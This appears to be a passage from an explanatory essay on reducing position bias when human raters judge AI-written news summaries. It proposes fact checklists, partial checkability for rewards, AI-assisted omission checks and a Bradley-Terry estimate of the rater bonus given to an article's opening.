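A checklist could correct a shared positional shortcut. One person reads the whole article and lists its facts, and other people see the list in random order and mark which facts a summary must include. For the Tarnford article, most would probably mark the pool closure wherever it appeared in the text. Any remaining position bias would depend on a fact's place in the list instead of the article, which is much easier to balance. The method also keeps what is valid about the inverted pyramid, because raters can still choose an important fact from the first sentence for its content. However,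 some facts are hard to judge without their context.

Each article needs a careful reading only once, to list its important facts. If making the list takes 15 minutes and checking a summary against it takes one, two summaries take 17 minutes, including the list, and 30 take 45. The list also makes summaries partly checkable, so developers could reward a model for each important fact its summary includes, much as LongRLVR rewards each correct passage.

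An AI assistant could also show raters facts that a summary leaves out and ask whether they matter. Current models are good at finding facts anywhere in a fairly short document, so they could help even if they are worse at judging which facts are important. The assistant would need its own relocation test, because raters are unlikely to notice an omission that it also misses. To correct shortcuts based on position within a long response, developers could assign different raters to check different parts of it.

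The two OpenAI summarization projects offer only indirect evidence that better rating conditions help, because the researchers changed other things besides the supervision of labellers.

Developers can use a slower task for only some labels. Suppose ordinary raters choose the closure summary in 37.8 percent of comparisons, and raters who have read the whole article choose it in 73.1 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gaps are −0.5 and 1, so ordinary raters give the opening a bonus of 1.5. With 400 careful judgements, chance would typically move the second percentage by only about 2 points. Developers could subtract the bonus from the reward model's scores, but only for similar articles. When the opening contains the main news, ordinary and careful raters may agree, and subtracting the bonus would penalize a good summary.
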